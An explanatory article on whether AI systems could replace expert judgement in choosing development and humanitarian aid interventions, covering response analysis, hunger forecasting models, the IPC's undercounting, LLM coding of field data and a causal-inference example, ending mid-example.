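# Whether AI could replace expert judgement in choosing development and humanitarian interventions

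## How aid agencies choose interventions today

Governments, UN agencies, charities and private foundations pay for programmes, called interventions, to improve the lives of people in poorer countries and in places struck by war or disaster. Development aid funds long-term work such as schooling, vaccination and farming. Humanitarian aid funds urgent help when a drought, an epidemic or a war leaves people unable to meet their basic needs. Both kinds of aid require choices, because money spent on grain cannot also buy mosquito nets, and a cash grant that suits a town with busy shops may do little for a village whose market has closed. So far, programme managers, nutritionists, economists and donor officials have made these choices.

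Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do some of the work that people rely on when choosing aid interventions, such as forecasting hunger, reading evaluations and drafting recommendations. How far AI could take over the choice itself depends on what the choice involves and how well people make it now.

### From a crisis to a programme

Aid workers use the term response analysis for the step between assessing a situation and designing a programme, when an agency decides what kind of help to give, in what form and to whom. The term has no formal definition. The partners behind the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed scale of how severe hunger is in an area, treat it as the link between analysing a situation and planning a programme. *Response analysis and response choice in food security crises* (Maxwell, Stobaugh and colleagues, 2013) gives a more demanding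 definition, in which the process must set both the objective of the response and the means of delivering it, and must minimise possible harm. Aid can, for example, distort local markets, feed a conflict or make its recipients a target for thieves.

Maxwell and colleagues also drew up a roadmap for the order in which to make the decisions, beginning with a needs assessment and a causal analysis. The needs assessment establishes who is short of food, how many they are, where they live, how badly off they are and how long the shortage will last. The causal analysis examines why they are short of food and whether things are getting better or worse. Two districts can have the same rate of child malnutrition for different reasons. The harvest may have failed in one, while the other has full shops but herders who have lost their animals and have no money to buy food. These districts need different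 help, but a count of malnourished children would not distinguish between them.

The agency then considers what the roadmap calls first-order options, which concern overall strategy. It can protect what people eat through food assistance, treat or prevent malnutrition directly, or protect the livelihoods people rely on to earn and grow their food. It may also conclude that the problem lies elsewhere, such as in dirty water or missing health care. Agencies can pursue several of these strategies at once.

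Second-order options are the ways of delivering the chosen type of aid. An agency that has decided on food assistance can hand out food, give cash, or issue vouchers that people exchange with local traders. Most of agencies' response analysis tools deal with this decision, and they mainly assess markets. Cash helps only if traders can bring in more food when demand rises. Otherwise, it may push up prices for everyone. Choices about nutrition are more settled. Once acute malnutrition passes a certain level, agencies start a treatment programme that varies little from place to place and has a good deal of evidence behind it.

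Third-order options cover whether recipients must work or send their children to school in return for aid, which households qualify, and how large the transfer or food basket should be. Any of these choices can force the agency to revisit an earlier decision. For example, it may have to reconsider vouchers if too few traders can join the scheme. Security, transport, government policy and recipients' preferences affect every stage.

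Maxwell and colleagues acknowledged that the roadmap is an ideal. They assembled it from many interviews and existing tools, and came across no agency that followed it.

### What settles the choice in practice

*What Drives Program Choice in Food Security Crises?* (Maxwell, Parker and Stobaugh, 2013), the journal version of the study, used the interviews to examine whether better analysis of hunger crises was driving the choice of programmes. That analysis had improved over the previous decade, and donors had begun to pay for a wider range of responses.

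Between early 2011 and mid-2012, a team at Tufts University interviewed about 150 people about how agencies choose their responses to crises. They included staff of donors, UN agencies, the Red Cross and charities, as well as government officials and global experts. Most of the field interviews took place in East Africa. Most agencies had no written procedure for choosing a response and relied on no particular tool. Experienced staff discussed the options, drew on quick assessments and their memory of earlier crises, and filled the gaps with assumptions.

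Maxwell and colleagues found that programme history, organisational capacity and mandate mainly shaped agencies' choice of overall strategy, which ought to depend most on evidence about needs and causes. Often an agency had partly made the choice before doing any assessment. Agencies that already meant to run nutrition programmes measured nutrition, and food agencies measured access to food, so each tended to find the need it was equipped to meet. One donor told the researchers that "certain agencies are going to propose certain activities", almost regardless of the circumstances.

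Donor funding also influenced the choice, and some interviewees considered it the strongest influence. Agencies usually negotiated with donors while the analysis was still going on, and rarely worked out the right response before seeking funding.

Even when agencies did an analysis, its content could matter little. Donors generally required a market study before funding cash or vouchers, and some staff said they could submit a proposal once the study existed, though they could not say what it had shown. Recipients' preferences came up in only about one in four interviews, often as support for what the agency already did. Food agencies said people wanted food, voucher agencies said they wanted vouchers, and cash agencies said they wanted cash. Some staff thought cash was much more dangerous than food aid, while others working in the same place emphatically believed the opposite.

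The study relies on open-ended interviews, and its ranking of influences is the researchers' interpretation of them. It did not measure how often habitual choices turned out to be wrong. The fieldwork covered food crises in one region when large cash programmes were still new, and agencies now use cash far more. The central finding is still hard to dismiss, because aid staff talking to researchers have more reason to overstate their use of evidence than to understate it.

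Choosing an intervention out of habit is sometimes reasonable. An agency that has distributed food for twenty years may well do more good with food than with a cash scheme that it runs badly, and staff who know a district can act while a formal analysis is still under way. Several people complained to the researchers of "paralysis by analysis". But hurried choices tend to persist. Maxwell and colleagues describe responses that agencies planned for a short emergency and continued for years, by which time people depended on them and change was very difficult.

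In Somalia in 2011, agencies could not choose an intervention by habit. The UN declared a famine there in July, caused at least partly by drought. Food aid would have been the expected response, but Al Shabaab, the armed group in control of the area, had forced out most of the agencies able to run a large food operation. Many observers thought cash was the only option left. Somalia had an informal banking system, a mobile-phone network and working markets, but agencies had mostly tried cash there on a small scale. It was unclear whether armed groups would tax or steal the money, and whether traders would bring in enough food to keep prices from climbing. Agencies and analysts carried out several studies of how markets would respond. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded body whose analysts forecast hunger, based its recommendation about cash on a rapid market assessment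 and a review of other risks. Agencies interpreted the analyses very differently. A handful of donors and agencies went ahead, and the cash programmes grew to a scale that few had attempted before.

A better forecast of how traders would behave might have shortened the agencies' argument but would not have ended it, because they also disagreed about how much risk of aid being diverted to accept when people were starving.

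A development funder faces a different problem. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend over five years on poverty in a peaceful rural district. The foundation can take a year to decide, and it can pay for a pilot. It can compare cash grants with bed nets, water treatment or extra teaching, or move to another country if the money would go further there. It can also consult randomised trials, which assign an intervention by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to it. The trial evidence on cash alone is extensive. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating aid, lists trials of unconditional grants, follow-ups of their long-run effects and a direct comparison of cash with vouchers. A funder can use such evidence to build a cost-effectiveness model, which estimates the benefit each intervention produces per dollar. Maxwell and colleagues, by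 contrast, concluded that agencies in food crises had little evidence about what works best under which circumstances. The agencies' evaluations mostly recorded what a programme had spent and delivered, and rarely compared it with an alternative.

### What AI could take over

Two kinds of AI system matter for these decisions. The first is a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past data to predict an outcome. Its builders might give it ten years of rainfall, food prices and reports of fighting for each district, and the level of hunger that surveys later found there. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the known results, and the builders then test it on cases not used in training. Such a model predicts one outcome, usually as a figure or a ranking, and its predictions can be badly wrong when conditions no longer resemble those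 in the past data.

A large language model (LLM), such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a more general tool. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then to follow instructions and reason through problems. An LLM can read a needs assessment, a market study and fifty evaluations, compare the response options and write a recommendation with reasons. It can also write and run calculations, or use forecasts from a machine-learning model. So an LLM can address the choice of overall strategy, for which Maxwell and colleagues found almost no tools except a couple of decision trees.

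Either sort of system could replace human judgement to one of three degrees:

- AI advises: people treat its output as one input among others and make the choice themselves.
- AI decides subject to human review: the system makes the choice, and a person can approve, change or stop it before it takes effect.
- AI decides alone: the choice takes effect without anyone examining the individual case.

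Nowak's AllotNet is a design for AI that decides subject to human review. It would rank households by need, plan within a budget and put together a queue for a person to work through, with the power to veto. It is not allowed to reject anyone by itself. Nobody has yet trained it on real decisions. In practice, the boundaries between the three degrees of AI involvement are less firm. A reviewer who has a thousand cases a day and approves nearly all of them is leaving the decisions almost entirely to the AI. One programme can also combine different degrees, for instance when officials decide to give cash and a model picks the recipients.

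Togo's Novissi programme used a machine-learning model to rank households by their mobile-phone data so that cash would reach the poorest 29%. In a 2022 evaluation of the programme's rural phase by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, the model missed 53% of the households it should have reached, as Nowak reports. Whether that is a good result depends on the comparison. The best alternative, a fully calibrated formula that estimates a household's poverty from visible facts about it, would have missed only about 37%, but it needs a comprehensive register of households, which Togo did not have. The options available to the government, which selected people by where they lived, would have missed between 55% and 67%.

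The Togo model performs worse than an ideal method but better than the methods actually open to the government, by a small or large margin depending on which one the government would have used. The same reasoning applies to the choice of intervention. An AI system should be compared with the decisions that agencies actually make, with short deadlines, fixed mandates and half-read market studies. The agencies in Maxwell and colleagues' study did not have a panel of experts with complete data and no institutional loyalties. The AI system should likewise be judged on how it performs in the field, with the data available in a crisis, rather than on its score on a tidy test set.

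This comparison lowers the standard that AI has to meet, but if better needs assessments did little to change what agencies chose, better analysis from AI may not change it either. Staff told Maxwell and colleagues that the existing tools were too complex, took too long and demanded too much expertise. An LLM could solve much of that problem, but it could not change a food agency's mandate or make a donor pay for something else, and its report could become another document produced only because a proposal requires it. AI that only advises might therefore change little, even if its advice were excellent. Giving AI the power to decide could change what agencies choose, but only if an agency and its donors first agreed to be bound by answers they might not like.

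Agencies' records of past decisions are also poor training data. A model trained to imitate those decisions would learn patterns such as food agencies choosing food aid. It could not distinguish sound choices from customary ones, because the records seldom show how a different response would have turned out.

When agencies decide separately, each may correctly conclude that its own cash programme is too small to disturb the local market, even though the programmes together drive up prices. Maxwell and colleagues call this a "fallacy of aggregation" and want a coordinating body to lead the analysis. AI systems that each advised a single agency would repeat the error, however well they reasoned. A shared system could avoid it if the agencies shared their plans with it.

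### Less aid and more software

These questions have become urgent because aid budgets have shrunk. Official aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). This was the largest annual fall on record. Humanitarian aid fell by 35.8%, to $15.5 billion. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the total decline in official aid. Aid dropped from 0.34% to 0.26% of donors' national income, according to an OECD press release (2026). These figures are preliminary, and the OECD projected a further fall of 5.8% in 2026.

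The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) brings together the yearly plans for emergency aid. Its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need. The plans aimed to reach 135 million of them at a cost of $33 billion, with a priority group of 87 million in case only $23 billion arrived. Even if fully funded, the plans would leave out 104 million people in need. By 21 April, the tracker on OCHA's *Humanitarian Action 2026* (2026) had recorded $6.81 billion, about a fifth of the requirement. Late in the year, the UN refugee agency had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

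When agencies have less money, each dollar they waste on a poorly chosen intervention leads to more deaths or more hardship. Analysis also becomes harder to afford because it draws on the same budgets, and donors were already reluctant to pay for it in 2011. Agencies set priorities long before they had machine learning, though often by crude methods such as selecting recipients by area, which Togo could have used. Nowak's claim that today's budgets leave no manual alternative for setting priorities on this scale is therefore too strong. Still, agencies are under pressure to hand some of the work to software, and they are responding to it.

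The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid charity, says in *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* that it uses AI across 20 projects. *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* (Annan, 2026), by the IRC's head of research and innovation, describes several of them, including an assistant for Signpost, a service that gives people in crisis information and guidance. The IRC tried the assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya while staff scored its answers for safety and for suitability to distressed people. The share of answers that passed rose from 52% to 77%, and staff reported working about 70% faster. Because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a person check every response and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

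In another project, the IRC is combining AI with satellite images to find children who do not appear in any census, so that vaccination teams can reach them. It hopes to find 10 to 20% more children and cut the cost per child by a quarter. Pilots are due to begin in Somalia. The IRC is also testing whether it can use data such as rainfall and displacement to predict a surge in child malnutrition early enough for its clinics to act.

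These systems help find need and deliver help, but they don't choose between food, cash and clinics. The IRC uses the vaccination tool after it has decided to vaccinate, and the malnutrition signals help it time a treatment it already offers. The agency's staff and donors still choose the overall strategy, and Maxwell and colleagues found that mandate and habit influence that choice more than evidence does.

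## Measuring and forecasting need

Maxwell and colleagues' roadmap begins with needs assessment, for which agencies responding to hunger rely heavily on two groups of experts. The IPC's working groups classify hunger area by area, and FEWS NET's analysts forecast it months ahead. Developers now build machine-learning models to do the same work and often report high accuracy. Those figures mean less than they appear to, because developers train and test most of these models on the experts' own classifications.

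### How the experts do it

The IPC scale has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. A household in phase 3 can barely feed itself, or can do so only by giving up things it needs to earn a living, such as its animals. The IPC's manual calls for urgent action from phase 3 upwards. Aid agencies use the classifications to direct about $6 billion a year, according to *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the assessments are.

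In each country, a working group of analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities meets several times a year, and a trained facilitator leads it through 12 steps. The main evidence comes from household surveys, which measure hunger in several ways, such as how varied people's diets are and whether anyone has gone a whole day and night without eating. The analysts also consider harvests, weather and aid deliveries. They then agree on the share of the population in each phase. The manual explains how to read each indicator but has no formula for combining them.

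An area's overall phase is the highest one that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. An area with 10% of its people in phase 4 and 10% in phase 5 is in phase 4, and so is an area with 80% in phase 4 and 5% in phase 5. The same colour on the map can mean an emergency for a fifth of the population or for nearly all of it, so an agency planning deliveries also needs the number of people in each phase. Even those figures don't show how much food each person lacks, according to *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance*, an article from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI).

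FEWS NET uses a comparable scale but builds its forecasts from scenarios. Button (2026), in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, describes the monthly routine from inside the organisation. Analysts set the scope of the scenario and describe the current situation. They write down assumptions about households' future food and income, then use these to project how well households will be able to feed themselves and what that means for the wider area. In a herding district, for example, they might assume poor rains and falling goat prices, and work out how much grain a family could still buy after selling its usual number of animals. Finally, they consider events that would change the forecast, such as a failed rainy season or an outbreak of fighting. The routine produces an estimate of how many people will need aid up to eight months ahead.

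### FEWS NET since the 2025 cuts

On 27 January 2025, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) ordered the contractor that runs FEWS NET to stop work. Context's *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts* reports that the website went offline two days later. FEWS NET relaunched the site that June and began to restore its regular reports, but FEWS NET (2025) acknowledged that the pause had left gaps in data collection. The US government has since closed USAID, and the State Department now oversees the network.

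The network is running again, but its coverage is less dependable than it was. It has not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Its updates on Somalia stopped in the summer of 2026, when the UN estimated that 6.5 million Somalis faced acute food insecurity. A regular outlook published on 14 August left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, to which the United States had cut aid. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, accused the government of not wanting its own system to document the damage. The State Department told NPR that reporting on the three countries would resume in September, and that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and "policy priorities".

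Other monitoring has also shrunk. The 2026 *Global Report on Food Crises*, which draws on the IPC and similar sources, counted 266 million people in 47 countries facing high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*. The report was meant to cover 65 countries, but Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that the other 18 had no usable data because of restrictions on collecting or sharing data, lack of money, and the low priority given to data collection.

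### How a model forecasts hunger

A machine-learning model can forecast crises without a meeting or written assumptions. Its training data pair a district's figures for one month, such as rainfall, vegetation, food prices, violent incidents and the number of displaced people, with a label, usually the phase experts assigned to the district some months later. The trained model uses this month's figures to estimate each district's probability of crisis.

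*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest such system so far. The team, which includes staff of the European Commission, the IPC, OCHA and the World Bank, assembled monthly data on 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. They trained one set of models on labels from the IPC and a sister system in West Africa, and another on labels from FEWS NET. The models forecast whether a district would be in crisis three, six and nine months later, and performed about equally well over all three periods.

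The researchers compared the models with random guessing and with a rule that predicts each district will keep its most recent expert classification. That rule is harder to beat than it sounds because hunger often changes slowly. The models generally beat both. But across all the districts with FEWS NET labels, the probabilities from one of the two leading models were not significantly more accurate than the rule's. They were significantly more accurate only in districts whose status had changed during the period. Neither comparison included experts' forecasts for the same months, so the results do not establish that the models forecast better than FEWS NET or the IPC.

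The study's main score, PR-AUC, combines the share of a model's crisis warnings that are correct with the share of actual crises it detects. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing gets a score equal to the proportion of cases that are crises, which varies from place to place. In districts whose status changed, the best model scored 0.87 on the IPC's labels and 0.84 on FEWS NET's. The other leading model scored 0.80 and 0.72 when it was trained only on earlier records and tested on January 2023 to May 2024.

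A model's score for a single country can mislead unless it is compared with the score from guessing. In Afghanistan, Machefer and colleagues' model scored 0.963 on the IPC's labels and only 0.404 on FEWS NET's. But the IPC's labels put Afghan districts in crisis 90.7% of the time, so guessing would have scored about 0.907. On FEWS NET's labels, which cover a longer and calmer period, guessing would have scored about 0.293. The model therefore improved on guessing by about 0.06 on the IPC's labels and about 0.11 on FEWS NET's, even though its score on FEWS NET's was much lower.

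The team also tried to predict emergencies, meaning phase 4 or worse, and escalations, in which a district deteriorates into crisis. Both were rare in the data, and the models predicted them too poorly for the researchers to continue. This is a serious limitation because a donor already knows that most of Yemen is in crisis, and would gain most from a warning that another district is about to enter it.

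News reports might supply that warning, since journalists often describe a problem before it appears in official statistics. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes a model that draws on more than 11 million articles published between 1980 and 2020. It counts how often coverage of each place uses nearly 170 expressions linked to food crises, such as references to pests, floods or rising prices, and then forecasts each district's phase up to 12 months ahead. The team tested it in 37 countries. In Yambio county in South Sudan, mentions of pests peaked in September 2016, as the fall armyworm spread, and experts moved the area from stressed to crisis five months later. The model predicted the change three months in advance, while a satellite measure of vegetation picked up the damage only one month ahead.

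Balashankar and colleagues report "46% higher accuracy compared to existing systems", but do not name those systems or say how they measured accuracy. The armyworm case is a single success that the developers selected, so it doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms. Other headline figures have even weaker support. A model deployed in Somalia and Yemen captures past crises with about 80% accuracy, according to Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025). A program that always predicted a crisis would be just as accurate in a country where four-fifths of districts are always in crisis. Pedersen's *CERES* (2026) presents an automated system that issues weekly forecasts for 43 countries, 90 days ahead. Pedersen had checked it against only four past emergencies and describes the results as no evidence of how it will perform, but has promised to publish a check of every forecast it makes,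 as more developers should.

### How good the experts are

AI has a lower standard to meet than the experts' authority suggests. *Inside the black box* examined 1,849 IPC assessments from 15 countries, made between 2019 and 2023, along with the survey results available to the working groups. Those results often disagreed. When a working group concluded that 30% of people were in crisis or worse, the measure of coping strategies typically implied about 20%, and a common measure of diet about 67%.

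Only 3% of the working groups' classifications fell outside the range that the manual allowed given the indicators, but the range was so wide that this is a weak test of whether the groups followed the manual. Fewer than half of the classifications matched the phase that most of the indicators pointed to. The researchers estimated how much weight each group had implicitly given to each indicator, and found that the weights differed between countries and between rounds in the same country. Some of this variation may be good judgement. A group might discount a survey because rain or food aid has arrived since, or because a question about selling livestock makes little sense where few people keep any. The researchers could not see the groups' reasons, so they could not separate local knowledge from arbitrariness or pressure from a dominant member.

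There is firmer evidence that working groups underestimate hunger, contrary to what many donors believe. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* found this bias in nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries, although a common worry among the more than 20 humanitarian officials and analysts interviewed for it was that the groups inflate the numbers to attract money. If groups judged each area on its merits, the share of people in crisis should form a smooth curve across all the areas. Instead, 46% more assessments than expected put the share at around 15%, just below the 20% threshold at which an area counts as in crisis, and fewer than expected put it just above.

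For the 1,849 assessments with survey data, the researchers also compared the official figures with a plain average of the indicators. The working groups had counted 226.9 million people in crisis or worse, while the average implied 293.1 million. By that measure, the IPC misses more than one in five people in crisis or worse. Most of the shortfall occurred well away from the threshold, and it was larger where the indicators disagreed more, which suggests that working groups choose lower numbers when they are unsure. They may also expect donors to suspect that the figures are too high.

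The size of the undercount is uncertain, because a plain average of imperfect surveys can also be wrong. Its direction is more certain, because the official figures still came out lower when the researchers left out each indicator in turn. They also tested whether the gap arose because the groups were allowing for aid on its way. Only Afghanistan had enough data to test this, and expected aid explained little of the gap there.

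### What a model learns from the experts

These faults pass into any model trained on the experts' labels. Suppose that surveys in a district imply, on average, that 24% of people are in crisis. The working group, unsure which survey to trust, settles on 18% and classifies the district as phase 2. If this happens often, the model learns to classify districts with similar rainfall and prices as phase 2. When it predicts phase 2 for another such district and the working group again settles just under the 20% threshold, the model's builders record a correct forecast. They would count a better model's prediction of a crisis there as a false alarm.

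Inconsistency between groups does less harm than a bias they share. If one group gives too much weight to diet surveys and another to coping strategies, their errors partly cancel out across thousands of training examples, and the model may apply the scale more consistently than the groups did. More examples will not correct an error that nearly all the groups make in the same direction.

Aid can also distort the training data, though less obviously, because experts classify an area after any help has arrived. An area where drought would have caused a crisis may be labelled "stressed" because agencies fed people in time, and a model trained on that label could predict too little hunger when a similar drought strikes without aid. Machefer and colleagues' training data end in 2024, and aid is not among the six groups of inputs they describe. Humanitarian aid fell by more than a third in 2025,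 so their model may underestimate hunger in places where food deliveries have stopped, although nobody has measured by how much.

It is hard to score anyone's forecasts of need, including the experts', because if a warning brings aid and the aid prevents the crisis, the forecast looks wrong. "If they're correct and effective, they're always wrong," said Hope Michelson, lead author of the published undercounting study, in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates severity of food insecurity*.

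When experts stop classifying districts, there is also nothing to check the models against. Machefer and colleagues found that their models still worked fairly well without the district's previous classification as an input, so such a model could have kept producing a map of Somalia through the summer of 2026. That is an advantage over a system that a single government can stop. But without new classifications, users could not tell whether the model was still right, since the map itself would not show any loss of accuracy, and its builders could not retrain it. Other inputs can disappear too, because governments publish many of the price series that models use and may stop doing so during a war.

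One way to avoid this problem is to train models on something that surveyors measure directly. *AI and Global Food Security* describes two examples. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, has tried a model in four countries that forecasts what people will be eating up to 60 days ahead, and Kenya's drought authority has worked with the University of California, Berkeley, on forecasts of acute malnutrition. Such models are not affected by the working groups' caution, but they still need fresh surveys, and each captures only part of what the IPC tries to measure. For example, a forecast of what people eat can miss a family that is eating normally for now by selling its last animals.

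### Language models and field reports

Much of the evidence about need is text from interviews, complaints, situation reports and field visits. Agencies collect more of it than their staff can read. LLMs can sort it quickly, and the best ones do so about as consistently as experienced people.

Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 versions of LLMs on 150 invented interviews in which refugees in a camp described what they still lacked. Two experienced coders assigned each interview to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or discrimination, and a senior researcher settled the few disagreements. The LLMs received the same instructions as the coders. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and set 0.8 as the threshold for reliability,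 which 32 of the 46 versions reached. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, and the worst scored 0.169. The two human coders' agreement with each other was 0.938. Several models reached 0.8 only in a mode that lets them reason before answering.

When the stronger models erred, they usually picked a need that the speaker had also presented as important. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a category with no basis in the interview less than 1% of the time. Models varied in how well they recognised needs that people expressed indirectly, particularly discrimination. If a clinic turns a woman away because of her ethnicity, a model may record a need for medical care. An agency acting on that record might send more medicine to the clinic, which would still refuse to treat her.

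The test was also easier than fieldwork. The interviews were in English, so they had no translation errors, and one of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had written them from the researchers' outlines. Marston and several colleagues work for KoboToolbox, which makes data-collection software with an AI coding feature, though they reported the results for every model, including the poor ones. Developers have released stronger models since the test in April 2026. Dialect, trauma and fear of speaking openly will remain difficult for these models, as they are for human coders.

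To write a situation report, a system has to decide what matters and support each statement. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that divides documents into short passages, groups them by subject, generates questions that an aid worker might ask, and answers them with citations. In a test on 1,117 documents about 13 disasters and conflicts, about 86% of the answers were relevant. Just over 76% of citations supported the statements they were attached to, and about the same share of statements had the support they needed. Humanitarian experts preferred the reports to those of other automated systems, although these experts had also advised on the system's design.

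Roughly one citation in four failed, so a reader would have to check the sources before acting on anything important, which uses up some of the time the system saves. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Neither study tested an LLM on the work of an IPC working group, which involves deciding which conflicting surveys to believe and estimating how many people are hungry.

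### Where specialists would use AI

In August 2026, 15 specialists published *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* in *Nature Food* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026). They include FEWS NET staff, who have an interest in not being replaced, but also Machefer and another builder of the 80-country model. The specialists want wider use of AI where structured data are plentiful, as in mapping cropland from satellite images, forecasting rainfall and harvests, or searching decades of FEWS NET reports for situations that resemble a new one. FEWS NET already uses LLMs to extract the links between causes of hunger from its old reports. The specialists are much more wary of using AI to predict acute hunger, because the data are sparse, the threats keep changing, and the parties to a conflict sometimes falsify information.

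In East Africa in 2022, according to the University of Maryland, some households were suffering the most severe form of hunger, but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts knew that the survey's hunger scale had shortcomings, so they looked at household debt, livestock sales and the animals' physical condition, and recognised the crisis early. A model that relied on the survey would have missed it. An LLM with access to the field reports might have found the same clues, but it would also have had to decide to trust those scattered reports over the statistics.

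FEWS NET once tried to count herds in East Africa from satellite images taken at noon each day. Cattle shelter under trees at that hour, so the images appeared to contain none. Dave English, a FEWS NET data engineer, told Button that such cases call for experts who know the setting. The example is a good argument for having someone check the data, but only a modest one against AI in general, because the error is easy to correct once someone notices it.

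English's other example is harder to answer. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, major exporters stopped shipping wheat and fertiliser, and prices soared. A model's training data from earlier years would have included no such shock. Experts had no precedent either, but they could reason from the war to exports, then to prices, and then to what a family in Somalia could afford. But their record with new shocks is mixed. Balashankar and colleagues point out that expert forecasts made shortly before the pandemic reached East Africa in 2020 considerably underestimated the hunger that followed. An LLM can write out a similar chain of reasoning, and a useful trial would have it do so every month, recording its forecasts alongside FEWS NET's before the outcome is known.

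Falsified data can mislead both analysts and models. An analyst may know that a local official exaggerates, which a model using the official's figures would not take into account. But analysts can also come under political pressure, because governments have seats in the working groups of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) and often resist the word "famine". Governments can less easily influence satellite measurements of rainfall, which models can use.

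WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* describes a commentary that proposes having independent auditors approve each version of a model and an analyst review every forecast before release. This is practical where FEWS NET or an IPC group works, and a disagreement between the model and the analysts would be a reason to look again at the district. It is harder in countries without usable hunger data, where nobody can verify the model's accuracy and the alternative may be no forecast. A high predicted risk could still justify sending a survey team there, which costs far less than a food operation and would collect the missing data.

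## Working out what is causing a crisis

Suppose a model correctly forecasts that, six months from now, 30% of the people in each of three districts will be in crisis or worse. In the first district, drought has destroyed the maize, leaving farming families with nothing to eat or sell. In the second, the harvest was normal but the price of grain has doubled. In the third, an armed group has closed the only road and the shops are emptying. An agency that saw only the forecasts might send all three the same aid, which would serve at most one of them well.

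To choose a response, the agency needs to know why people will go hungry and what would change if it intervened. Forecasting models do not provide this information, though their builders sometimes suggest that they do. LLMs can help, but they do much better when someone has already framed the causal question.

### From a diagnosis to a response

Economists have set out the reasoning for one part of the choice, whether to give cash or food, as a decision tree. *A Market Analysis and Decision Tree Tool for Response Analysis* (Barrett, Lentz and Maxwell, 2007) presented an early version. According to that paper, agencies used to ship food from abroad by default, although logically this should have been their last choice. *Flexible Response to Food Insecurity* (Barrett, 2009) gave a fuller version, developed with the charity CARE.

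The agency first checks whether hungry households can reach a local market, how much more food they would buy if they received money, how much more traders could supply at about today's cost, and whether the traders compete with each other. It should consider giving at least some food if the answers suggest that giving cash would raise prices steeply, and at least some cash if they suggest a small rise. It also asks which form of aid households prefer, and may choose a mixture.

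If some food is necessary, the agency looks for nearby markets with spare grain. It estimates whether its purchases would push up prices there, and whether buying nearby would discourage the region's farmers more than overseas shipments would. If neither is likely, it buys locally or regionally. Otherwise, it considers shipping food from overseas.

With invented answers, the three districts come out like this:

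| Question | Failed harvest | Price spike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can households reach a market? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it is nearly empty |
| Extra food they would buy with cash | 500 tonnes a month | 500 tonnes a month | 500 tonnes a month |
| Extra food traders could supply at about today's cost | 800 tonnes a month | 800 tonnes a month, if they chose to sell it | Almost none |
| Do traders compete? | Yes, about 20 wholesalers | No, three wholesalers hold back stock | Hardly, since few have anything to sell |
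| Would cash push prices up steeply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What do households prefer? | Cash | Food | Food |
| Can the agency safely buy food nearby? | It does not need to | Yes, the next province has a surplus | No, neighbouring areas are short too |
| Response | Cash | Local or regional purchase | Imported food |

The district that lost its crop needs cash, because families there can't afford maize but traders can bring it in. In the price-spike district, cash would mostly enrich the three wholesalers. If prices there had instead risen because grain became more expensive abroad, and many local traders were competing, the same decision tree would have led to cash. Choosing a response therefore requires knowing why prices doubled.

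For a blockade, the decision tree leads to imported food, but it includes no question about whether a convoy can get past the armed group. Negotiating to reopen the road may be the most useful response, but a market analysis would not suggest it.

Agencies still face the choices in the tree. The World Food Programme's *Market analysis* lists whether cash is the best form of help, how each form affects markets, and whether to buy food locally or abroad. Agencies cannot settle these questions by rule of thumb. *Impacts of the 2016-17 Food Insecurity Response Program on Maize Prices* (Baulch, Gondwe and Chafuwa, 2018) followed daily prices in ten major markets in Malawi during a large relief programme that used both food and cash. It found almost no effect from either, although textbook reasoning suggests that free food lowers grain prices and cash raises them.

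An LLM with a good market study could work through the tree in seconds. The hard part is answering questions such as how much more food families would buy if they received cash. Data collected when the agency was not acting may give the wrong answer, because the question is about what would happen if it did.

### Seeing and setting

Statisticians write P(outcome | X) for the probability of an outcome in cases where X is present. They write P(outcome | do(X)) for its probability if someone intervenes to bring X about. The two probabilities can differ widely when something else influences both X and the outcome.

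In a hypothetical group of 200 villages, half are near a paved road and half are remote. A charity has built grain stores, mostly in the roadside villages, which its trucks can reach. The stores do nothing to prevent hunger, so the risk of crisis is 10% in roadside villages and 50% in remote ones, with or without a store.

| | With a store | In crisis | Without a store | In crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
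| Roadside villages | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Remote villages | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| All villages | 100 | 18 | 100 | 42 |

Only 18% of the villages with a store are in crisis, against 42% of those without one. A donor looking at the bottom row might pay for a store in every village. The result would be:

P(crisis | do(store)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30

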